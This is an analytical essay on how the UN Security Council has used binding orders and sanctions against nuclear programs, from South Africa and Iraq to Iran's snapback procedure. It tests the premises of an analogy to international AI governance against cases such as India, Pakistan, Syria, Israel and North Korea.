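India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Neither had joined the NPT or the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the General Assembly had adopted in 1996 but which has never entered into force. On 6 June the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172. During the debate Slovenia, one of the four sponsors, acknowledged that the two countries could "legitimately argue" that they had broken no treaty obligation. Fry infers that the Council therefore had to create a new obligation so that it could hold them responsible for any later test.

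The United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998) gives the full text of the resolution. The Council condemned India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests and demanded that the two countries hold no more. It called upon them to stop developing nuclear weapons, producing material for them, and working on missiles that could carry them. It encouraged other states to prevent exports that could help either program. It did not mention Chapter VII and imposed no sanctions. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, approved of the absence of sanctions because he considered those that some governments had imposed on their own unjustified.

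Council members disagreed about what the resolution they had just adopted required. According to Fry, China's representative said it demanded "in explicit terms" that India and Pakistan adhere to both treaties. Costa Rica's representative called it an appeal, and the American representative spoke of convincing the two countries that disarmament was in their own interest. Fry thinks that "calls upon" created binding duties here, as he thinks it did in most of the cases he studies. He even argues that the Council bound every state to stop nuclear testing, because it called upon all states to refrain from testing "in accordance with" the CTBT.

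That is hard to believe. Resolution 825 on North Korea used the same verb, and Mutalov classes it as non-binding. China and the United States had signed the CTBT but not ratified it, and they are unlikely to have accepted the treaty's main obligation through a subordinate clause about South Asia. The demand that India and Pakistan stop testing is more plausibly binding, because "demands" is a stronger verb and Article 25 does not confine binding decisions to Chapter VII.

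India complained that the Council had not let it take part in the discussion. Two days after the vote, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told parliament that India regretted the Council's action, in a statement that the Acronym Institute reproduced. Pakistan's representative blamed the Council for emboldening India by neglecting its own responsibilities. Some states that had voted in favour were also critical. Gambia's representative said that one set of rules for some states and another for the rest could not be justified. Costa Rica's representative admitted that, for what he called "reasons of global balance", the Council had never protested against earlier nuclear tests, which included tests by France and China as recently as 1996.

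India and Pakistan declared moratoriums on testing, which Fry says essentially gave effect to the Council's demand, and neither has tested since. But each had just finished a series of tests and had its own reasons to stop, so the resolution may have had little influence on their decisions. Both kept their weapons, went on building missiles, and still have not joined the NPT.

The Council had acted similarly towards Israel, another state outside the NPT. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Council condemned the attack in resolution 487 and called upon Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. It imposed no sanctions, and Israel did not comply.

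### Weapons that no treaty had banned

The Council has gone much further against other states without a treaty to rely on. Its first binding measure against a nuclear program concerned South Africa, which was then under apartheid and did not join the NPT until 1991. In resolution 418 (1977), the Council imposed an arms embargo and ordered all states not to help South Africa develop nuclear weapons. Mutalov describes this as the only time during the Cold War that the Council restricted a state seeking nuclear weapons. The Council found that South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat to the peace, given its racial policies and its attacks on neighbouring countries.

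Iraq in 1991 is a more detailed example. After a coalition authorised by the Council drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687. It required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The nuclear part of the order had a treaty behind it, because Iraq was an NPT party with a secret nuclear weapons program. No treaty barred Iraq from possessing chemical weapons, since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use in war and the Chemical Weapons Convention did not exist until 1993. Iraq had signed but not ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, and the resolution "invites" it to ratify, although it orders the weapons destroyed. The missile limit did not come from any treaty.

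Four months later, in resolution 707, the Council also suspended part of Iraq's rights under the NPT. It ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activity until it had fully complied, except for the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. This went well beyond the Council's later order that Iran suspend enrichment.

The ceasefire depended on Iraq's acceptance, which it gave on 6 April 1991. Fry argues that Iraq hardly had a choice, comparing it to an unruly customer who leaves a bar because the bouncer threatens to throw him out. He adds that Article 25 bound Iraq to accept the decision anyway. Both points seem legally right. But the Council was dealing with a state that had invaded its neighbour and lost the war, and governments might not support similar terms against a state that had only built something they found alarming.

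The Council also had to provide its own inspectors, since the IAEA covers only nuclear material. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy the other weapons, and replaced it in 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Both relied heavily on intelligence from governments. Hans Blix, who ran UNMOVIC, accepted it but shared no information in return, and he required his staff to be UN civil servants, which made them look more impartial. Fry judges that both bodies were quite successful in removing Iraq's weapons. The Council can therefore supply inspectors without a treaty, although Iraq obstructed them for years and readmitted them in 2002 only as American and British forces gathered nearby.

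Near the end of the Iraq case, in February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the Council with intelligence that Iraq was hiding weapons. Fry writes that the other foreign ministers read out prepared speeches instead of examining his evidence. The Council never expressly authorised the invasion that followed, and the invaders found no such weapons. Fry proposes that the Council require corroboration for intelligence from national agencies, at least when someone proposes force, but accept evidence from treaty bodies more readily. His proposal would make the lack of a treaty a greater disadvantage, since the Council would have to find corroboration without a treaty body's help.

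### Rules for every state

On 31 January 1992 the Council met at the level of heads of state and government for the first time. In a statement by its president, the members described the proliferation of any weapons of mass destruction as a "threat to international peace and security". The statement was not binding, but these words are close to those of Article 39 and do not mention any treaty. The Council repeated the statement in the preamble to *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*, and affirmed the same idea in resolution 1540 six years later. Fry takes this to mean that the Council now presumes any such proliferation to be a threat but must still weigh the facts of each case.

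In resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, the Council applied this idea to every state. It acted under Chapter VII because it feared that terrorists would obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must not help non-state actors get these weapons, and must pass and enforce laws against anyone who tries to get them. They must also secure related materials and control their export, transit and financing.

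Much of this was new, because the NPT does not mention non-state actors or require states to pass criminal laws. Fry reviewed the published safeguards arrangements of 78 states and found no such requirement in them either. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention already required its parties to criminalize the acts it forbids. By September 2007, 124 states had reported their laws to the committee that oversees the resolution. But reporting a law is easier than enforcing it, and the resolution leaves each state to decide what counts as "appropriate effective" controls.

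Critics objected that resolution 1540 was legislation. The Council responds to a particular danger when it orders North Korea to stop testing, but in 1540 it set general rules of indefinite duration for nearly two hundred states, most of which had no vote. Fry counts about an hour of formal debate before the vote. That excludes months of negotiation and an open debate earlier in the month, but the process was still much shorter than a treaty would require, and governments could not decline to ratify the result. Repealing it requires the agreement of all five permanent members, who can also veto any rule they don't want to follow.

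Fry answers, as he does on disarmament orders, that states accepted the Council's wide discretion when they joined the UN. He is probably right about the Council's legal power. The drafters of resolution 1540 also specified that it did not "conflict with or alter" the rights and obligations of parties to the NPT and the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Anyone who cites the Nicaragua dictum against him, that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments, would have to reconcile it with the Council's actions against South Africa, Iraq and North Korea.

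The objection is much stronger as a point about legitimacy, and Fry partly concedes it. He expects states to be less eager to comply with a resolution that lacks the amendments they wanted or runs against their interests. He also quotes the legal scholar Inger Österdahl, who argues that the Council may lawfully act arbitrarily but loses legitimacy once its choices are visibly arbitrary. The Council needs governments to write the laws and staff the borders, and a government that resents a rule can pass the required laws but do little to enforce them.

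### Whether the Council needs a treaty

The first premise of the argument about AI fails as a claim about law. The Council has given binding orders to a state outside the NPT, to a state that may have left it, and about weapons that no treaty forbade. Resolution 1540 bound every state at once. A lawyer can dispute any one of these decisions, but together they make it very hard to argue that the Council may only enforce promises states have already made.

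The political version, that the Council would not in practice have agreed on sanctions without a treaty, does better.

| Target | Treaty position | Council action |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1977 | Outside the NPT | Binding arms embargo and ban on nuclear-weapons help |
| Israel, 1981 | Outside the NPT | Condemnation of its attack; call to accept safeguards |
| Iraq, 1991 | In the NPT; no treaty against possessing its chemical weapons or missiles | Binding order to disarm, backed by sanctions and the threat of force |
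| India and Pakistan, 1998 | Outside the NPT and the CTBT | Condemnation and demands; no sanctions |
| All states, 2004 | Varied | Binding duty to pass and enforce laws; no sanctions |
| North Korea, 2006 | NPT membership in dispute; no treaty against missiles | Binding orders and sanctions |

Apart from South Africa, three states built nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT, and the Council sanctioned none of them. South Africa was already an outcast because of its racial policies and attacks on its neighbours. Iraq and North Korea, which the Council did sanction, had joined the treaty, and Iraq had also invaded Kuwait. This pattern is consistent with the Council punishing a weapons program only when the state had broken a promise or committed some other serious offence.

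The same pattern would appear if treaties were irrelevant and the Council spared states that were large or had powerful supporters. India is a large country, Israel has the support of the United States, and in 1998 at least one permanent member opposed sanctions on India and Pakistan. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require the case of a weak state without powerful supporters that had never joined the NPT and was building a bomb. No such state has come before the Council, partly because nearly every weak state joined the treaty.

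What the Council did after choosing a target is somewhat better evidence. Iraq had promised not to have a nuclear program but had never promised not to possess chemical weapons, and the Council treated the two much alike. It also banned North Korea's missiles, which no treaty covered, along with its nuclear tests. A treaty therefore seems to matter more for getting a state onto the Council's agenda as an offender than for deciding what the state must give up.

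The NPT also had some influence over states that never joined it. When the Council addressed India and Pakistan in 1998, it recalled that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, urged both to join, and called the treaty a cornerstone of the international regime. The treaty did not bind them, but it gave the Council a standard for judging them that almost every other government had accepted. The word "proliferation" in the 1992 statement depends on the same standard. It would be hard to explain why an Indian test threatened the peace but a French one did not without the NPT's distinction between the five permitted nuclear powers and all other states.

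Even the missile ban depended partly on the treaty, since the Council's main concern was that the missiles could deliver nuclear warheads. The Council has never sanctioned a state over a technology unconnected to a weapon that most governments had already agreed to restrict. The first premise is therefore more defensible in a weaker form: the target need not have accepted the rule, but it helps a great deal if nearly every other state has.

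## What makes a state an outlier that sanctions can reach

In step 2 of the argument about AI, an outlier target must have no veto, no patron on the Council, and an economy that outsiders can pressure at bearable cost.

Only the first condition is fixed. Iraq had a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union from 1972 and bought much of its weaponry there. But in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Soviet Union voted for a near-total trade embargo in resolution 661. Whether a permanent member will protect a given state therefore depends on the issue and the year. Economic exposure also changes, since a government that expects sanctions can stockpile goods and look for new suppliers.

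### Outliers and rogue states

In 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, grouped Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea together as states that defied international norms, and American officials came to call them "rogue states". In *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy*, Robert Litwak, a Wilson Center scholar and former National Security Council official, argued that the policy behind the label was politically selective and that America's main allies rejected it. He also argued that lumping together very different countries made it harder for officials to adjust when circumstances changed, and he preferred a separate strategy for each state.

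The Obama administration called Iran and North Korea nuclear "outliers" instead. *Outlier States* (Litwak, 2012) describes this as a change in aim as well as vocabulary, from replacing the two regimes to bringing them back into "the community of nations".

Both labels describe how a state behaves, while the three conditions above describe how well protected it is. The two do not always match. Cuba was on Lake's list without having a nuclear weapons program. Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and it is hard to think of worse behaviour by nonproliferation standards. Two months after he confessed in February 2004, the Council adopted resolution 1540, which bound all states without naming any. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for it.

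### Why a permanent member can vote in its own case

Because the duty to abstain under Article 27(3) covers the peaceful settlement of disputes but not sanctions, France could single-handedly veto sanctions against itself.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on this division at Yalta in February 1945. They accepted that no great power should be able to block discussion of its own disputes, but none of them would join an organisation that could order sanctions or military action against it. They also had a practical argument, since the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland without stopping the war. Enforcement against a great power might well mean another world war, so the founders designed the Council to act only when the great powers agreed or at least stood aside.

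Even where the duty to abstain applies, governments can usually avoid it. The Charter distinguishes a "dispute" from a "situation", and a member can claim that the matter is only a situation, or that it is not a party to the dispute. Other members have rarely insisted that it abstain. In October 1986, for example, the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling for full compliance with the judgment Nicaragua had won against it at the International Court of Justice.

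A sponsor could not bring sanctions within the abstention rule by presenting them as part of a peaceful settlement, because the power to order sanctions comes from Article 41, which is in Chapter VII. The rule takes away a permanent member's vote only at the stage where the Council has little power to compel that member.

### What the permanent members gained from the NPT

Permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions against their friends as well as themselves. The Council has still imposed nuclear sanctions, partly because the five permanent members had a common interest in the NPT, which let them keep their arsenals while limiting new ones. For the United States and the Soviet Union, which led the negotiations, fewer nuclear states meant keeping a military advantage, more influence over allies, and less risk that a smaller state would drag them into a nuclear war. The Soviet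 government was especially keen to prevent a West German bomb.

Fry compares the Security Council's coercive powers to the sword of Damocles, hanging over every state in disarmament negotiations except the five permanent members. Each new nuclear state would reduce those members' privilege, so they have a reason to use their powers together even when they disagree about much else.

This common interest took more than twenty years to develop. When the NPT entered into force in 1970, only three of the five nuclear-weapon states belonged to it. The government in Taipei, which had no nuclear weapons, still held China's seat on the Council. Beijing took the seat in 1971 but attacked the treaty as a superpower monopoly, and neither China nor France joined until 1992. Before then, France had helped Israel build its reactor at Dimona, and China had reportedly given Pakistan a bomb design. The Council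 imposed all its sanctions on North Korea and Iran after 1992, once every permanent member belonged to the treaty.

The permanent members all benefit if there are few nuclear states, but each may still want an exception for an ally when it gains more from keeping that ally than from enforcing the rule against it.

### The charge of double standards

Many governments think it hypocritical that the states enforcing the ban keep nuclear weapons themselves. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

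The usual reply is that the other parties agreed to the unequal terms. They joined the NPT voluntarily and gained help with nuclear energy and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. In 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely, though they could have chosen a fixed period. A state that has accepted this bargain cannot fairly treat the inequality as a reason to break it.

This is a good answer to a complaint that the Council treats Iran worse than France. It is weaker if the nuclear powers neglect their own disarmament obligations. It also does not answer Zarif's complaint that the Council punished Iran while leaving Israel alone. India even gained access to reactors and fuel without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with states that do not accept full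 safeguards.

Consent also fails to explain why the Council should treat two parties to the same treaty differently, as it did with Iran and Syria.

### Syria: a breach without sanctions

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following April, American officials published photographs and said the building had contained a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria, an NPT party since 1969, had not declared a reactor there. Its government said the building was a non-nuclear military site.

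The Syrians cleared the rubble and put up a new building before they let IAEA inspectors visit in June 2008. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium that did not match Syria's declared stock. Syrian officials suggested that the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. For the next three years Syria refused to let the inspectors return to the site or visit three others that seemed connected to it. In May 2011 the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

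The IAEA Board found Syria non-compliant on 9 June 2011 and reported it to the Security Council, by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. The majority was much weaker than in 2006, when the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran. The main difference was that China and Russia, which had voted to report Iran, voted against reporting Syria. The Council discussed the report in a closed meeting that July but did not adopt a resolution or issue a statement.

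Russia and China argued that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten the peace. The argument has some merit, because sanctions are meant to change what a state is doing, and Israel had already destroyed the most dangerous part of the program. But Syria was still keeping inspectors out, and the Council had sanctioned Iran partly for denying inspectors the access they asked for. The timing also hurt the nuclear case. Syrian forces were shooting protesters in the spring of 2011, and Russia was angry that NATO had used a Council resolution on protecting civilians in Libya to help overthrow its government. In October, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on the repression in Syria that raised only the possibility of sanctions.

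Russia's protection of Syria had limits. After a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. The Security Council made the plan binding in resolution 2118, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia supported the order to disarm but kept sanctions out of it. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions that other members had proposed over later chemical attacks.

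### Israel: condemnation without sanctions

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting operation. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had not found it in breach. Israel was outside the treaty and had almost certainly built nuclear weapons.

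In resolution 487, adopted unanimously on 19 June, the Council sided with Iraq on nearly every point. It condemned the attack, recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology and said Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress". It also called for safeguards in Israel, and so judged Israel partly by a treaty it had never signed.

Iraq had wanted sanctions. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, negotiated the text with Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoun Hammadi, and the United States accepted strong wording on condition that the text imposed no penalties. The United States briefly withheld some fighter aircraft that Israel had ordered, then delivered them. Seven months later, after Israel had extended its law to the occupied Golan Heights, the United States vetoed a draft that called on states to consider taking measures against Israel. It would very probably have vetoed any draft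 imposing sanctions over the reactor too.

American officials tried to restrain Israel's nuclear program in the 1960s. Historians have used declassified documents to piece together the terms of an understanding that President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached in 1969. Israel would not test or announce a nuclear weapon, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT. The arrangement helped nonproliferation somewhat, because an unacknowledged arsenal puts less pressure on neighbours to build their own. It also left the United States with little reason to do more than voice support for the Council's demand for safeguards.

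### Seven cases side by side

The table compares the two states with the five from earlier sections. "Patron" means a permanent member that was willing to block sanctions over the weapons program when the Council considered the matter.

| State | Treaty breach found | Patron | UN sanctions over the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Yes, 2005 | None in 2006–10; Russia and China weakened the measures but voted for them | Yes, from 2006 |
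| North Korea | Yes, 1993 | None in 2006–17; China limited the measures but voted for them | Yes, from 2006 |
| Iraq | Yes, 1991 | None after it invaded Kuwait | Yes; the 1990 embargo over Kuwait became a means of disarmament in 1991 |
| Syria | Yes, 2011 | Russia and China | None |
| Israel | No, outside the NPT | United States | None |
| India | No, outside the NPT | Probably Russia, which opposed sanctions in 1998 | None |
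| Pakistan | No, outside the NPT | Probably China | None |

Whether a state had a patron fits all seven outcomes, while whether it breached a treaty fits six. This comparison favors patronage as the explanation, but it is partly circular because a state's escape from sanctions can be taken as evidence that it had a patron. The Council did not vote on sanctions against India or Pakistan in 1998, when it adopted resolution 1172, so the evidence that a permanent member would have vetoed them is indirect. Syria and Israel are better evidence because their patrons showed their positions separately, Russia and China for Syria in the Board's vote and the United States for Israel in its later veto.

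Although there are few cases, Syria's is enough to show that a treaty and a formal finding of breach do not guarantee sanctions. The cases of Israel, India and Pakistan show much less, because each state was outside the NPT and probably also had a patron.

The table also leaves out cases that never reached the Council. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. The IAEA Board expressed "serious concern" but did not find the country in non-compliance. There were respectable reasons for leniency, since South Korea had volunteered much of the information and the quantities were very small, but it was also an American ally. If friendly governments can keep a case away from the Council, a count of vetoes understates how much protection a patron gives.

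The Council has never sanctioned a permanent member, so none of these cases could show how it would treat one. The voting rule is much better evidence of that than history is.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

The effect of nonproliferation sanctions on states' conduct is hard to judge because the states that end up under sanctions are not a random sample. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions have succeeded mostly by deterring weapons programs before any sanctions are imposed. Since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of penalties credible, leaders who depend on the United States for trade or protection have had good reason not to start a program. The leaders who start one anyway are mostly those with little to lose, so the record of sanctions looks poor because they fall on the states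 least likely to give in.

Miller tested this with a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that sanctions deterred dependent states from starting programs but were ineffective at stopping programs already under way. Nearly a dozen countries began a program between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of his research.

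Other changes in the same period could account for some of the decline. More states joined the NPT, exporters began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s, and the Cold War ended. It is harder for these changes to explain Miller's finding that states dependent on the United States are more likely to show restraint, though a close ally may also feel safe enough not to want a bomb. His argument about credible threats is most persuasive where American pressure visibly changed a government's plans.

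Taiwan is the clearest example of an outlier that sanctions can reach. The United States pressed it to stop suspicious work in the 1970s. In 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled, American officials made Taiwan shut down a research reactor. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller qualifies the claim that sanctions cannot stop an existing program, arguing that they can if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of punishment.

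Taiwan and South Korea both relied on American protection, which the United States could threaten to withdraw. A patron can therefore restrain a state more than the Council can, if it wants to. The United States often did not want to restrain Pakistan. During the 1980s it waived penalties because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and it cut off most aid only in 1990, after those forces had left. This complicates step 2 of the argument about AI, because a patron protects a state from UN sanctions but may also pressure it privately.

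### How often UN sanctions succeed

Miller studied American sanctions, while the best-known data on UN sanctions come from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials. Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018), in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)*, divide 23 sanctions regimes into 63 episodes, starting a new episode when the measures or their purpose changed substantially. They judge the sanctions effective 22 per cent of the time.

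Sanctions can aim to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, constrain it by making forbidden activity harder, or signal that it has violated a norm. *How and when do sanctions work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, assesses these purposes separately and reports a success rate of 10 per cent for coercion and 27 per cent for constraining or signalling. So a ban on centrifuge parts is more likely to slow a program than to persuade a government to abandon it.

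These percentages are uncertain. An early analysis of 56 episodes, the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), gave an overall rate of 31 per cent, and rates of 42 and 43 per cent for constraining and signalling. The estimates have since fallen, which suggests that they are sensitive to how researchers code a small number of complicated cases. The same document calls isolating the contribution of UN sanctions the hardest part of the analysis, because other measures always accompany them. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker, 2015) found that diplomacy accompanied 97 per cent of the episodes and sanctions by individual states accompanied 63 per cent.

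Only about a tenth of the episodes, roughly six, concern nonproliferation, so the overall rates reflect civil wars in Africa more than nuclear programs. The database also measures effectiveness as of 1 January 2014, according to the *Targeted Sanctions* page of the Graduate Institute, Geneva. It therefore misses the 2015 deal with Iran and the much harsher sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017.

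Nuclear cases may be harder than average. *Back to the Future*, a chapter in *The Evolution of UN Sanctions*, argues that the UN's practices suit failed or failing states better than well-organised governments such as those of Iran and North Korea. Biersteker and van Bergeijk add that authoritarian rulers can shift the losses from sanctions onto their opponents. According to Biersteker, sanctions strengthened authoritarian rule in 54 per cent of the episodes in the consortium's data.

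### Iran's oil and North Korea's trade with China

Economic exposure seems to matter a good deal. Using a different database of almost 200 cases, most of them not UN sanctions, Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about a third of sanctions succeed overall. The rate was almost half where trade between the two sides had been worth more than 10 per cent of the target's economy.

Iran was exposed to sanctions because it sold so much oil. The Council never banned those sales, although in resolution 1929 it noted a possible link between energy revenue and the nuclear program. But under an American law of December 2011, foreign banks risked losing access to the American financial system if they handled payments for Iranian oil. Countries that cut their purchases significantly could get an exemption, and the president had to determine that other producers could supply enough oil before the penalty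 could apply. These provisions kept the cost bearable for buyers such as Japan and India. The European Union stopped importing Iranian oil in July 2012.

Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. The International Monetary Fund estimated that revenue from oil and gas exports dropped from $118 billion to $63 billion in one fiscal year. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on sanctions relief, and his government signed the interim nuclear agreement that November.

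Judging by the sequence, lost oil income probably helped bring about the agreement, but sanctions were not the only cause. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by then, up from a few hundred in 2006. The American government had also softened its position by accepting that Iran could keep some enrichment. Most of the economic pressure came from measures the Council had not ordered.

China accounted for more than 90 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade. After the Council banned most North Korean exports in 2017, China's recorded imports from North Korea fell from about $1.7 billion that year to about $0.2 billion in 2018. Kim Jong Un stopped nuclear and long-range missile tests and met President Trump. At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex, if the United States agreed to lift the most damaging UN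 sanctions. The offer suggests that sanctions hurt enough for him to bargain over them. However, he did not offer to give up his weapons, and the summit failed.

The undergraduate thesis *Economic Vulnerability and Nuclear Behavior* (Vicic Hajdinjak 2026) attributes the different outcomes to Iran's dependence on oil exports and North Korea's mostly closed economy, which relied on aid from its patrons. That is plausible, but North Korea also already had nuclear weapons, and giving them up is a much larger concession than limiting enrichment. Its economy was in fact highly exposed, but almost entirely to China. The second and third conditions for an outlier target were therefore largely the same for North Korea, because China had to be willing both to let the sanctions pass and to enforce them. China also worried that too much pressure might bring down the North Korean government.

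Targets also have to believe that giving way will bring relief. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) argues that nonproliferation policy towards North Korea had limited success when it combined sanctions with economic and political incentives. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, CNAS, 2019) makes a related criticism of American policy. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after 1991, but the sanctions stayed and the United States still invaded. Libya gave up its programs in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow Muammar Qaddafi. In 2018 the United States left the Iran deal and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. A leader who knows this history may decide that disarming is more dangerous than enduring sanctions.

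Bell and Tretter (2023) expect the United States to become less able to make and uphold nonproliferation deals, and to have to "pay more" when it does. If they are right, fewer states will be exposed as Taiwan was, even among those with no patron to veto for them.

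## What happened when the permanent members split over Iran and North Korea

Between 2006 and 2017, China and Russia voted for every resolution that imposed sanctions on Iran or North Korea. They have since blocked new sanctions on North Korea and refused to recognise the return of old ones on Iran. The text of the NPT did not change in that time, and Iran remained a party. These disputes therefore help separate the two conditions in the argument about AI, which are a treaty in force and agreement among the permanent members.

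### North Korea: a veto on new sanctions, then on monitoring

In December 2017 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2397, promising further measures if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. The United States counted six such launches in the first five months of 2022 and proposed tighter sanctions. On 26 May, 13 members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime*, 2022). It was the Council's first split over punishing North Korea since 2006, according to DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022).

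China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, argued that ten sanctions resolutions had not resolved the problem and that the United States had given North Korea nothing in return for its restraint in 2018. Russia's ambassador called further sanctions inhumane. Both governments preferred a non-binding statement and had their own draft to relax some existing measures. They were right that the sanctions had a poor record. But China and Russia had voted for resolution 2397 after North Korea tested five nuclear devices under sanctions, so the record alone cannot explain why they changed their votes.

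Russia's next veto ended the monitoring of the North Korea sanctions by a panel of eight experts. Since 2009 the panel had investigated breaches and reported to the Council's sanctions committee, and the Council had always renewed the panel's one-year mandate unanimously. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports.

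Russia's representative said that the panel repeated biased Western information and that the sanctions no longer reflected events. According to South Korea's ambassador, Russia had also wanted the whole sanctions regime to expire after a year unless the Council renewed it. That would have mattered far more than ending the panel, because any permanent member could then have ended the sanctions by vetoing their renewal. The sanctions currently have no end date, and any permanent member can veto their removal.

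Western governments said the reason for the veto was simpler: the panel had begun to investigate Russia. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The timing supports this explanation, since North Korea had started sending Russia ammunition for its war in Ukraine in September 2023 and the panel covered the trade in its final report. The panel closed on 30 April 2024, but the committee continued and states still had a legal duty to apply the sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* points out.

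### Monitoring from outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven states set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The eleven are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes the team as a voluntary collective.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team investigated the same trade that the panel had been investigating. Its *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) alleges that in 2024 North Korea sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles and as many as 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition. It also alleges that Russia sent back air defence systems and far more refined oil than the Council allows. All these transfers would breach resolutions that Russia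 had voted for.

Much of the evidence comes from unnamed member governments, and outsiders cannot check it. The figure of 9 million rounds is well above an independent estimate in the same document. The Open Source Centre, a research group, used public information to estimate 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. Other findings have firmer support. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined missile remains in Ukraine and identified them as North Korean. In April 2025, Russia and North Korea both acknowledged that North Korean troops had gone to Russia.

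The team's second report, in October 2025, covered cybercrime. It attributed at least $1.65 billion in thefts between January and September of that year to North Korean hackers, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. Russia cannot veto such reports, and no Russian or Chinese expert can weaken them.

But without Chinese and Russian experts, the new team's reports are easier to dismiss. The old panel included both, so its findings could not be taken for one side's opinion. North Korea calls the new team illegal and says it has nothing to do with the UN, according to The Standard's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*. Some Council members also seem to think the team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate, according to the *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent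 organisation that follows the Council's work. Meanwhile, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in April 2026 that North Korea had "a few dozen" warheads and had probably built another enrichment plant.

### How snapback works

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran expected a split of this kind. Western governments wanted a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, without giving Russia or China a chance to veto them. The answer was snapback, a procedure in resolution 2231 that runs as follows:

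1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it considers "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. A 30-day period begins. If no member proposes a resolution to continue sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. The Council votes. If it adopts the resolution, relief continues.
4. If it adopts no such resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions resolutions apply again.

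A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but under the snapback procedure it could veto only the continuation of sanctions relief, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by voting no. They accepted this in 2015, when they voted for resolution 2231. The procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Nearly every other member of the Council, including Britain and France, rejected this argument, and its president took no action.

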